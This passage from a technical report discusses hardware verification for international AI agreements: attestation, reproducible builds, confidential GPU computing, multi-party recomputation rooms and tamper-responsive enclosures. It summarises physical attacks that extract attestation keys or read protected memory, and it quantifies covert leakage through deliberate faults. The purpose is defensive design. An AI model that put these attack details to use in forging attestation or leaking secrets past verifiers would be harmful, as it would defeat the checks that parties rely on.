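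Both parties also have to know what they are signing. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. Ruiloba Portilla lists three ways to approve checking code: an outside auditor can inspect it, several reviewers inside the AI company can sign it, or trusted software can review it in a secure environment without revealing it. The verifier has little reason to accept the company's own reviewers. The checking program need not contain the prover's secrets, so the simplest option is for both sides to read all of it.

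The prover may want to keep its inference code secret. The server could run this code in an isolated area where it cannot alter the checking program, and compare the code's hash with the one in the prover's manifest. The verifier would then not need to read the code to know that the server ran the declared version.

#### Builds that both sides can repeat

Auditors read source code, but the server runs a compiled version of it. Whoever compiles it could insert something the auditors never saw. With a reproducible build, the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because the tools add details such as the time or a folder name.

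Each party can compile the approved source on its own computers and compare the resulting file's hash with the other party's. If the hashes match, both can sign the file. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* provides tools for repeatable builds. A back door in the compiler would give both parties the same corrupt file, so they need to audit the compiler too.

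AI-chip drivers and firmware are harder to check. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its service for approved values, the company generates those values when it builds the software. People without the full source code and build tools cannot repeat that process.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties simulate an approved start-up together in a confidential environment and record the hashes it produces. This would give them a list of hashes that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's, though it wouldn't reveal a back door already present in the software they started.

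The parties should also record every approved version in a transparency log, a list that nobody can edit without others noticing. The Trusted Computing Group points out that such a log stops an operator from installing a malicious version and later hiding the fact, but does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

#### Old versions and emergency updates

A signature on an old version of a program stays valid after someone finds a flaw in that version, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the Open Compute Project requires devices to reject outdated firmware. A chip can keep the lowest acceptable version number in fuses or in a counter that only goes up. According to CHIPS Alliance documentation, Caliptra has a fuse that turns this check off, so inspectors have to confirm that nobody has set it.

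If this protection lets the server load only the latest version of everything, an honest re-run might fail. The workload may have run weeks earlier with older mathematical software, and the newer version may round numbers differently. One solution is to ban old versions of the firmware, operating system and checking program, but keep approved copies of older mathematical software for use in the isolated area.

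Joint signing also slows urgent repairs. If someone discovers a flaw that exposes model weights, the prover will want to stop the server at once, but a prover with something to hide might also welcome the pause. The verifier might refuse to sign a repair it hasn't had time to study.

A workable rule would let either side suspend new re-runs but require both to sign before re-runs resume. During a suspension, the prover would keep making commitments and storing its records, and the deadline for deleting those records would move later by the length of the suspension. The verifier could then challenge the same records afterward, so a false alarm would delay a check without letting the prover avoid it. The agreement would still need to limit how long one side could block a repair.

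The parties also have to install updates in the right order. The Open Compute Project recommends activating a new signing key and updating the backup software before revoking the old key. Otherwise, a server might revoke the key that its only working backup depends on.

### Linking the software to a verdict

Attestation can show that the right software loaded, but the verifier also needs to know that this software produced a particular verdict. Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates for a related purpose. Secure boot on the prover's ordinary AI chips would load system software that checks what the prover declares about its code, models and data. That software would then certify the results, or sign a log for later checking on a trusted group of machines.

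A prover could try to delete an inconvenient certificate. Baker and colleagues would therefore have each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. When the verifier asks for the count, the chip's signed answer would include a nonce, so the prover can't pass off an older, lower count as current. Chips in a group would also check that the others are running the same system software, to prevent the prover from mixing in chips that keep no records.

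A recomputation server could issue similar certificates for its own work. Each would contain the challenge number, the commitments opened, the hash of the checking software and the verdict. Consecutive numbering would reveal a missing verdict.

TRACE, a 2026 industry specification, offers a possible format. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it to document what AI agents do, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which took over its governance in August. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains a hash of the model weights, measurements of the hardware platform, details of how the software was built, the result of the attestation check and a link to a transparency log. It has no fields for a challenge or the outcome of a re-run. The developers warned that the format might change before version 1.0.

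TRACE builds on several older standards, and a recomputation server could use many of the same ones.

| Standard | What it provides |
|---|---|
| RATS (IETF) | Names for the roles in attestation and the evidence that passes between them |
| EAT (IETF) | A format for signed claims about a device |
| CoRIM (IETF draft) | A format for lists of approved measurements |
| DICE (Trusted Computing Group) | Device keys that depend on the software |
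| SPDM (industry body DMTF) | Messages that parts of a server use to request and return measurements |
| TRACE (Linux Foundation) | One signed record that combines attestation with details of the workload |

Contracts based on these documents should use the word "verifier" carefully. In RATS, the "verifier" is whoever assesses the evidence, and the "relying party" acts on the result. In an AI agreement, the prover also has to assess the server's evidence before handing over its secrets, which makes it a verifier in the RATS sense.

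Ruiloba Portilla surveyed 84 standards, partly with AI tools, and found none that specified the code for sampling and re-running workloads. Only 12 applied specifically to the type of chip that does most AI computing. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) describes the existing technologies as a patchwork and argues that governments cannot make agreements about them without precise standards.

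### What a valid report cannot show

A valid report identifies the software that loaded, but that software may still have flaws. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and that people found more than a thousand vulnerabilities in it over a few recent years. A recomputation server does only one job, so it could use a much smaller system. Some hypervisors, programs that keep different areas of a machine separate, have only tens of thousands of lines. Proving mathematically that the code behaves as specified is more realistic at that size, though it still takes a lot of work.

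An attacker may also take control after the start-up checks. The prover writes the records that the server opens, so it could craft a malformed record that exploits a bug in the checking program. Spina and colleagues recommend repeating some checks while the machine runs, every 60 seconds by default, but acknowledge that these can miss an attacker who stays within expected behaviour. A recomputation server can also restart from approved software before each batch of challenges, so that an intrusion does not carry over to the next.

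The measurements are only as reliable as the first program the chip runs. If that program is malicious, it can report the hash of a legitimate one. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips and scanning the memory that holds this program. The parties would also need to confirm that the chip really uses the security block they inspected, since a manufacturer could include an open-source design as a decoy.

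#### Keys in the manufacturer's hands

A manufacturer normally controls both the key that signs firmware and the key that certifies devices as genuine. Joint signing limits the damage from misuse of the firmware key, because the chip also requires the parties' signature, but it does not protect against misuse of the certification key. A manufacturer could use that key to certify a signing key made on an ordinary computer. Software could then use the signing key to produce reports that pass verification as coming from a genuine chip, even though no such chip exists. A government could order a manufacturer to do this, or steal the certification key.

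A thief could also copy a single chip's device secret at the factory. To guard against this, Caliptra lets the owner add up to 32 bytes of random data after delivery. At the next restart, the chip derives a new identity from the device secret and the added data, so a thief who has only the device secret cannot reproduce it.

The owner still has to make sure that the new identity comes from the real chip, because a thief who can intercept messages during registration might substitute a false one. For a recomputation server, both parties could connect to the chip by a direct cable in the sealed room, watch it generate its new identity, and each write down the public key. They would accept only that key from then on, so a newly certified fake would also be rejected.

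This procedure still can't detect a back door that was in the chip from the beginning, and Caliptra's designers do not claim that it stops attackers who cut the chip open. A verifier that built the server itself may accept these risks, but the prover has good reason to doubt reports from a rival's chip.

#### Honest machines that fail

A server can fail attestation even if no one has tampered with it. NVIDIA reports that some of its chips can permanently switch off a faulty section of memory and keep working. This changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values, so genuine chips failed attestation.

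The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong signal could lead to equipment worth millions being condemned. Under an agreement, it could also start a diplomatic dispute. If a server fails the check, the parties should therefore stop using it, preserve the evidence and test a spare, but they should not treat the failure alone as a violation.

### Acceptance checklist

NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* is a useful commercial template. It lists the hardware, firmware and software that an operator should record, names who is responsible for each, and calls for tests that should fail as well as tests that should succeed. Inspectors from both parties could run the following checks together before the server receives any real secrets, and repeat the relevant ones after each update.

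| Item | Accept the server if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Both parties have the same list of programmable parts, with models, serial numbers and firmware versions | Open the case and compare |
| Signing keys | The fuses contain the agreed keys, and nobody can add another | Try to add a key to a spare chip |
| Secure boot | It is on for every part, and no setting can turn it off | Change one bit in each program in turn; the server must not run it |
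| Joint signing | New software needs both parties' approval | Offer software that only one party or only the manufacturer has signed |
| Source code | Both parties have audited the code and compiled it into identical files | Compare their hashes with the attestation report |
| Closed software | The parties have listed each program they cannot rebuild and accepted the risk in writing | Compare its hash with the values from a jointly observed start-up |
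| Old versions | The version check is on, and nobody has set the fuse that disables it | Offer the previous signed version |
| Debugging | Every report shows that it has been off since start-up | Turn it on in a spare chip and confirm that attestation fails |
| Attestation | Every chip supplies a fresh report tied to this connection | Replay an old report, then forward one from a spare server |
| Device identity | Both parties watched each chip generate its identity and recorded its public key | Present a genuine chip that is not on the list |
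| Verdicts | Each has a number and a signature that links it to the challenge and the software | Remove one and confirm that the gap shows |
| Failures and emergencies | The parties have agreed who can suspend the server, how long records must last and what allows it to restart | Rehearse an urgent update and a false alarm |

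## Keeping the prover's data secret with trusted execution and encryption

With attestation, the prover can find out which software will receive its data, but the server's operator may still be able to read that data. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can read the memory of each, so anyone who controls the hypervisor can too. The industry calls hardware that prevents this confidential computing, and a recomputation server could use the same products that cloud companies buy. Those products protect customers against dishonest administrators, but a state with a laboratory is a much stronger opponent.

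### A virtual machine its operator cannot read

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) runs its own operating system and ordinary programs in memory that the processor encrypts. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which has a later form called SEV-SNP. Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

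*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains how the processor uses encryption to isolate each CVM. The processor gives each CVM its own temporary key, and a circuit on the chip encrypts the CVM's data when it is written to the memory modules and decrypts it when it is read back. The hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only ciphertext there. According to Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the keys are stored in hardware registers that no software can read, whatever its privileges.

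Even when memory is encrypted, someone watching it can see which addresses the processor uses and when. Researchers have also recovered secrets from other traces, such as the processor's performance counters. Many of these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same machine. A recomputation server has no other customers, so the parties can forbid every program except the re-run and the checks. They should also approve the hypervisor, because an operator could start a second CVM beside the first and, as Gloria Z points out, a valid report from one CVM gives no information about the other.

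### Adding the AI chips

Most of a language model's arithmetic happens on AI chips called GPUs, and a CVM blocks attached devices, including GPUs, from reading its memory. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial solution with its Hopper generation of chips. Gu and colleagues studied one of these, the H100, and NVIDIA describes the detour that the data takes:

1. An administrator switches the GPU to confidential mode. The setting takes effect only when the GPU next resets.
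2. The driver inside the CVM and a control processor on the GPU agree on a master secret. They derive separate session keys from it for commands and for data.
3. The driver encrypts the weights and inputs and places them in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The operator can read this area too, but finds only ciphertext.
4. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
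5. The GPU runs the model and returns the results, encrypted, by the same route.

The weights and the user's question are unencrypted inside the GPU. The GPU's main memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA does not claim to stop an attacker who opens the package and probes it. Such an attack is difficult and would probably ruin the chip. According to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, an H100 in confidential mode blocks direct outside access to its memory and turns off its performance counters.

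Slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* report that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not the data describing the queue they wait in. On a recomputation server, this unencrypted data might give hints about a secret workload, so the prover would want to know what an observer could infer from it.

Outsiders have trouble answering questions like that because most of NVIDIA's system is closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it by intercepting messages and reading patents. They could not be certain which of two security processors signs the GPU's attestation reports, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They consider the difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Still, their uncertainty shows that a foreign inspector would be far from able to audit the design.

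### Models that need several GPUs

The H100s in Gu and colleagues' tests had 80 gigabytes of memory each, so eight of them hold 640 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Re-running a leading model therefore requires protection that covers many GPUs at once, and NVIDIA's products have been weakest at providing it.

NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its confidential-computing software describe two arrangements, one with a single GPU per CVM and one with eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them in a single CVM. In the eight-GPU arrangement, the CVM and the GPUs encrypt what they send each other, but the GPUs send data to one another unencrypted. That data includes intermediate results, and someone who recorded enough of it might learn about both the model and the user's question. The release supported only one GPU per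 CVM for NVIDIA's newer B200 chips.

NVIDIA's next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to close this gap. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. StorageReview (2026) reports that the rack encrypts data on every internal connection, including those between GPUs. The rack would suit large models, but the parties would have to inspect and attest far more hardware than in an eight-GPU server.

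#### What the protection costs in speed

NVIDIA's release notes mention a slowdown of up to 10% in the eight-GPU arrangement. This came from a bug in one version of the software that GPUs use to communicate, and the next version fixed it, so the figure should not be treated as the overhead of confidentiality. The notes give no general overhead for multi-GPU work. Results from Hopper would also be a poor guide to Vera Rubin, which has to encrypt the traffic between GPUs that Hopper leaves unencrypted.

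Edgeless Systems attributes most of the overhead to encrypting data between the CVM and the GPU. When a server re-runs inference, most of this data is the model's weights. Loading a trillion-parameter model moves about 500,000 times as much data as sending a 2-megabyte request. A server can avoid reloading the weights for every challenge by handling all the challenges for one model together. The parties should measure loading and computation separately, with confidential mode on and off.

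Confidential mode also restricts the software. NVIDIA lists dozens of functions that do not work in this mode, and GPUs in different servers cannot use a common method of exchanging data directly through their network cards. If the prover's original program used one of these functions, the server would need a modified program, which might round numbers differently. The parties should check for this before the first challenge.

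### Following one record through the server

Suppose the verifier challenges the record of the lease question. The prover's data passes through the following stages on a Hopper server.

| Stage | What is in encrypted form | Who holds the key | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Recorded traffic, weights and code | Prover | Size of the files |
| Transfer | The same files, inside an encrypted connection | Prover for the files; both ends for the connection | Size and timing of the transfer |
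| Key release | The key to the files | Prover, and then also the CVM | Everything, if the attestation report is a forgery |
| Main memory | The CVM's private memory | Processor hardware | Pattern of memory use |
| Link between CVM and GPU | Data and the content of commands | CVM and GPU | Some details of the command queue |
| GPU memory | Nothing | Nobody | Everything, to someone who can probe inside the package |
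| Links between GPUs | Nothing | Nobody | Intermediate results |
| After erasure | Remnants in main memory | Nobody, once the temporary key is gone | Anything the wipe missed |

#### Releasing the key

The prover can send the encrypted files ahead and hold back the key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a commercial design in which a program called a key broker holds the key until the server passes attestation, then sends it directly into protected memory. Whoever runs the broker decides which attestation reports are acceptable, so under an agreement the prover should run it. NVIDIA also warns that the protection does not cover storage or network connections between applications, so the prover must encrypt those itself.

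Gloria Z warns that if a server loads weights before the other party has accepted its report, the secrets will be on a machine that nobody has checked yet. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver blocks work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but a user can do that by hand. The prover is safer if the broker withholds the decryption key until the report is accepted, because the files are useless without it.

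Nobody can take a key back after releasing it, but the prover can limit the damage by encrypting the records for each batch of challenges with a new key. A thief who steals one key can then open only one batch. This does little to protect the weights, because every batch that involves a model needs its weights, so a single theft during any session could expose the whole model.

Keeping sessions short by restarting the CVM between batches also provides new session keys. In the August 2025 release, neither the eight-GPU arrangement nor the B200 could change its keys while running, and NVIDIA acknowledges that an attacker could collect ciphertext over a long period and try to break it. Restarting also renews the limited supply of numbers that encrypted transfers use up. Transfers fail when that supply runs out.

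#### Erasing the data and proving it

When a CVM shuts down and the processor discards its temporary key, any ciphertext left in main memory can no longer be decrypted. Data in GPU memory is not encrypted, so it needs to be overwritten. A program can report that it has overwritten the data, but trusting the report requires trusting the program.

Amodo Design has been testing a stronger method called proof of secure erasure. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, explains that the checking party sends the machine a short random seed, which the machine uses to calculate a very long series of values that fill its memory. The checking party then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time for the machine to recalculate them. Correct answers show that the new values fill the memory, leaving no room for the old data. Amodo Design developed this method for checking the prover's data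 centre. On a recomputation server that the verifier owns, the prover would do the checking instead.

The firm first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached drive. Based on tests on larger hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping the main and GPU memory of one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. The estimate excludes disk storage, which is far slower to wipe. One test drive averaged about 160 megabytes per second, compared with an advertised 4,000.

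The memory that holds the wiping program cannot itself be wiped. Amodo Design hopes to keep this memory below one gibibyte, about a billion bytes. That is much smaller than a model's weights, but it could hold more than 50,000 algorithmic secrets of 20 kilobytes each. The prover therefore has good reason to insist that the server never leave the sealed room intact, and that both parties watch its memory being destroyed when it is retired.

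### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, university researchers published three attacks on server TEEs. Each used cheap equipment and physical access to a server, but they did not all break the same guarantee.

| Attack | What failed | Affected products | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Attestation and secrecy of protected memory | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Under $1,000 |
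| Battering RAM | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of protected memory, and attestation on Intel | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they obtained the secret key with which an SGX machine signs its attestation reports. Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Intel confirms that Battering RAM let the researchers read and change memory that SGX should have protected. KU Leuven adds that a data centre maintenance worker could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

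Both attacks on Intel were on processors that use an older type of memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had fully trusted status. With that key, they could sign a false report about any software on any computer. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they bought theirs second-hand for less than $1,000.

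They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work with no TEE protection. A forged processor report let them present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. A key broker that accepted both reports would send the key to the model's weights to an unprotected machine.

#### Why the manufacturers will not fix them

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work, but they say TEEs were never meant to resist someone with this kind of physical access. Intel decided not to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same view of the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no remedy because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

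Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel does not claim that this mode stops WireTap or TEE.fail.

Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to Intel's decision to use a weaker kind of encryption so that it could protect as much as a terabyte of memory on servers. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger protection but could apply it to only 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that no software update can change the encryption circuit in existing processors, so a real fix requires new chips.

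### A server in a building that one party controls

The manufacturers' position may be acceptable to a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, since the cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers and keeps strangers away from them. But under an agreement between rivals, the owner of the building that houses the servers may be the most likely attacker. Gloria Z therefore includes physical attacks among the threats that a treaty has to address.

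The damage depends on who gets access. If the server is in the prover's data centre, the prover could steal the attestation key and use it to forge matches. The prover would need to open the case only once, because a stolen key continues to work afterwards, even on other machines. If the verifier controls the building, the greater danger is that it will read the prover's weights while the server is using them.

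Accepting only the registered keys of particular chips, as described above, makes forgery harder because a cheat must then reach the one processor in the sealed room, instead of buying any processor of the right type and extracting its key at home. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have begun to adopt either such lists of keys or checks on a machine's location. Neither measure helps once someone has extracted the registered processor's key.

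Both parties would therefore have to guard the server from the moment they inspect its parts, including during transport and repairs. Seals should cover the circuit board and memory modules as well as the outer door, since the attacks took place inside the case. If supervision lapses even briefly, the parties should assume that the attestation key is no longer secret. They would then replace the processor and register the new one together, which is easier than arguing for months over whether an old report was genuine.

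### Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

A secure enclosure could provide some of this protection automatically. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes one in its design for FlexHEG, a system that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. An open-source "guarantee processor" would monitor each AI chip and check its work against agreed rules. The enclosure around both would protect them from physical interference.

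Petrie and Aarne distinguish two levels of protection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one also permanently disables the chip before the intruder can extract its keys or get around the rules. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past work, because it deters a party that fears being caught. Guarantees about future use require tamper response, because evidence of tampering won't deter a party that has decided to break the agreement openly.

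Because a recomputation server checks only past work, tamper evidence is largely enough for the verifier, who can discard any verdict issued after the enclosure was opened. Evidence of a theft comes too late for the prover, who would benefit much more from an enclosure that destroys the keys and wipes the memory at the first sign of intrusion.

FlexHEG's standard of security may also be too low for recomputation servers. Petrie and Aarne want to ensure that nobody can tamper with a large number of chips undetected, which makes sense when a violation requires thousands of them. But a single compromised recomputation server could approve false records from a whole data centre or leak its most valuable model.

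A recomputation server is easier to enclose than a data centre full of chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier development, starting when the manufacturer begins work. They propose fitting enclosures to existing hardware as a faster option. For a few racks in a guarded room, the parties could also afford to spend far more per chip than the roughly 1–2% that they consider acceptable in typical cases.

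The enclosure still has to let out heat, allow repairs and avoid false alarms. A false alarm in a tamper-responsive design would destroy expensive hardware and might look like an attack, so the parties would need spare servers and an agreed procedure for examining the remains. Baker and colleagues list suitable tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

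### Algorithms that the parties can replace

Guards and enclosures cannot help if a cryptographic algorithm turns out to be weak. For example, nobody can replace the memory encryption algorithm in Intel's server processors, so its weakness lasts as long as the chips do.

Quantum computers are one foreseeable threat. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards, a set of algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

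A recomputation server may stay in use for years, and in that time someone could find a mathematical weakness in its cryptographic algorithms. The new standards are a sensible starting point, but the parties should be able to change algorithms without redesigning the server.

| Use of cryptography | What a serious weakness could allow | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on software and attestation reports | Forged updates and reports | Require two signatures based on different mathematics |
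| Encryption of stored and transmitted files | Reading copies that someone made earlier | Keep even encrypted files inside the building |
| Hashes used as commitments | Swapping a recorded workload for another with the same hash | Commit to each record with two different hash functions |
| Memory encryption in the processor | Reading the server's memory | Keep tested replacement processors in storage |

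If the server relies on one signature algorithm to authenticate updates and someone breaks it, an attacker can sign a malicious update as easily as the parties can sign the repair. A second algorithm must therefore be in place beforehand. Caliptra 2.0 takes this approach by putting two signatures on its certificates. After switching algorithms, the server must also refuse the old one, or an attacker will ask to use it.

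In an agreement between the United States and China, one side could learn of a flaw in an encryption algorithm first and be unwilling to describe it. Each party should therefore be able to demand a change of algorithm without giving a reason. The parties could approve several alternatives in advance, so that such a demand would not require new negotiations or let one side introduce an algorithm that only it knows how to break.

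### How much to rely on a TEE

Researchers disagree about whether TEEs deserve a central place in verification. Baker and colleagues treat the security features of AI chips as one of their six layers and think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But they describe its security problems as severe, partly because the parties may not trust the suppliers. They propose developing open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, having many experts examine them, and persuading the makers of leading chips to adopt them. Aarne's work on standards and Petrie and Aarne's open-source guarantee processor also aim to make the hardware good enough to trust.

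Gloria Z argues that large companies have their own commercial reasons to find and fix flaws in TEEs, since Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on them. Gloria Z considers most of the known security problems fixable, except for manufacturers' control of the keys that certify chips, which has no settled solution. But a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state, so commercial demand may produce much less security than a treaty needs.

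MIRI's researchers are more sceptical about relying on TEEs between rival powers, as the doubts of Scher and Thiergart and of Cankaya show. If machines with different owners check each other's results, as Cankaya proposes, a TEE can be at most one layer of protection.

The 2025 attacks support the sceptics' doubts about existing hardware. They used cheap equipment and worked on current processors, and the manufacturers declined to offer a remedy. Hardening may still be possible, since Intel once sold processors with stronger memory protection, although they protected much less memory. Even with better encryption, a company that one government may be able to coerce would still control certification.

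Both camps could accept a TEE in a server meant for use in the next few years, because it protects against remote intruders and careless or dishonest administrators. Before approving the design, reviewers should assume the TEE has failed completely and confirm that the room would still keep the weights from leaving, and that a check that doesn't rely on the same chip would still catch a false verdict.

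## Using several servers when no chip is trusted by both sides

A check that must still work if any one chip fails needs machines from more than one maker. Cankaya's MIRI draft bases the whole design of its recomputation room on this idea. Each party brings hardware it trusts, and nobody has to trust anyone else's.

### Why two rivals cannot share a chip

Transistors work because the manufacturer adds traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Cankaya reports that researchers have built a working back door by changing only where the dopants are placed. The altered chip has no extra circuits and the same layout as an unaltered one, so the difference would probably not be visible even under an electron microscope.

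Attackers could also hide malicious circuitry in a block that the chip's designer gets from an outside firm, or swap a piece of silicon when the factory assembles the package. No software update can repair such a flaw after delivery. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single inspection method gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

Inspectors would also need to know what an uncompromised chip looks like, but the leading manufacturers keep much of their designs secret. A government can avoid this problem for its own use by controlling the supply chain of a fairly simple chip, and some air-defence networks already use such chips. But this takes years and gives assurance only to the government that controls the supply chain.

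Nuclear inspection systems such as CIVET, described above, limit the problem by using simple hardware. They are called information barriers because they release only an agreed conclusion. TRIS, another information barrier, uses custom hardware for a single operation, analyzing a compressed radiation spectrum. Even so, a review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. An ordinary language model with 32 billion parameters needs about 32 billion multiplications per token, far too many for hardware that simple.

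### Three clusters in one room

Cankaya's design puts at least three small clusters of machines in a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster. The clusters come from separate supply chains and run different software. Cankaya assumes that a party will trust only chips made and assembled in its own country, however carefully it has inspected the others.

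A challenge passes through the room as follows:

1. The verifier sends the hashes it wants to open over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover watches the link through splitters and can raise the alarm if any light travels backwards.
2. The prover supplies the recorded traffic, the model and the description of how the workload ran. Splitters send the same light signal to every cluster, so each receives identical data.
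3. Each cluster checks the hashes, re-runs the workload, screens it for violations and writes a verdict in a fixed format.
4. Splitters copy each verdict to the other clusters for comparison. If any verdict differs, nothing leaves the room.
5. The prover's equipment re-sends the agreed verdict as a new light signal, and the verifier's cluster receives a copy to check.

The last step removes hidden signals that comparing the contents would miss. A rigged laser could signal through tiny changes in the colour of its light, but these changes disappear when the prover's equipment converts the light into electrical bits. The same step also removes signals hidden in the timing, as described above.

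All parties must be able to inspect the splitters, one-way links and enclosures. A basic splitter is two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics that could hide a program. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to replace, so that inspectors can take any of them to a laboratory without warning.

Each side then depends mainly on its own machine. A false match cannot leave the room unless the verifier's own cluster also reports a match. The verifier's cluster cannot add the prover's secrets to a verdict, because the message would no longer match the one from the prover's cluster. If there were only two clusters, a disagreement would not show which one was wrong, and the third provides some evidence. All the clusters must still agree before anything leaves, so a majority is not enough.

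This gives the prover a veto, because it could make its cluster disagree whenever a verdict went against it. But the verifier would notice the missing verdict, and Cankaya treats every disagreement as grounds for investigation.

### A small controller and a fast accelerator

Ordinary AI servers run such huge and complicated software that even the party that owns a cluster would struggle to secure it if it consisted entirely of them. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a small controller, which makes the security-critical decisions, and a fast accelerator, which does the heavy arithmetic.

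The controller manages memory, reads file headers, checks that both parties have signed a program and compares results. Engineers could build it from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, and keep the logic simple enough to prove correct. The accelerator can be a commercial AI chip that the cluster's owner does not trust. Allowing untrusted accelerators also widens the choice of third party, because few countries make their own.

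The controller gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the recorded result, so a rigged chip cannot simply return a copy of it.

A model normally writes an answer one token at a time, but a re-run is faster if the accelerator receives the whole recorded answer and processes all the tokens together. The answer is then no longer secret from the accelerator, so the controller has to withhold something else. In Cankaya's example, it withholds a set of intermediate numbers that the prover claims the model produced while generating the answer.

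The prover could also hide the expected numbers in its description of the workload for a rigged accelerator to read. The controller should pass on only the details that the re-run needs, in a fixed format with no room for anything else.

Withholding the result makes a false match difficult, but a rigged accelerator can still return a wrong answer on purpose.

### What a deliberate fault gives away

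The verifier's cluster could leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement that blocks a verdict, so the parties need to agree to a limit on faults.

The leak can be larger if the room releases a separate verdict for each challenge, because a rigged machine can choose which challenges fail. If *k* out of *n* challenges fail, the pattern of failures can carry log₂ C(*n*, *k*) bits, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 3,200 challenges, three faults can carry about 32 bits, and 33 faults can carry a 256-bit encryption key.

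The parties can bring the leak back to one bit per batch by releasing a single verdict for the whole batch, at a time fixed in advance. With one batch a week and a limit of five failures a year, the pattern of failures could leak about 21 bits a year, less than three letters of ordinary text.

The limit cannot be zero, because hardware that nobody has tampered with also makes mistakes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites rates of roughly one silent data error per 10,000 to 100,000 hours of GPU use. At those rates, three racks with 72 GPUs each would have one error every 2 to 19 days, although some errors would not affect a verdict.

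A random error will probably disappear if the clusters run the batch again. The schedule should therefore leave room for a second run before the fixed release time, so that nobody outside can tell whether one took place. Only a disagreement that persists through the second run would count towards the limit.

### Where the design could fail

The comparison catches some attacks and misses others.

| Attack or failure | Does the comparison catch it? | What else the parties need |
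|---|---|---|
| One cluster gives a false verdict | Yes | A procedure for finding out why |
| The verifier's cluster adds data to its verdict | Yes | A limit on repeated faults |
| The third party secretly helps the prover | Yes, if the verifier's cluster is sound | Protection for the verifier's cluster |
| Every cluster has the same exploitable flaw | No | Independently designed hardware and software |
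| A cluster transmits by radio or through its power cable | No | Shielding, filters and sensors |
| The prover never declares a workload | No | Network taps and other checks on the data centre |

#### Flaws that the clusters share

Aircraft and spacecraft have long used redundant computers that check each other, mostly to protect against accidents. An accident is unlikely to affect different machines in the same way, but an attacker will look for a weakness the machines share.

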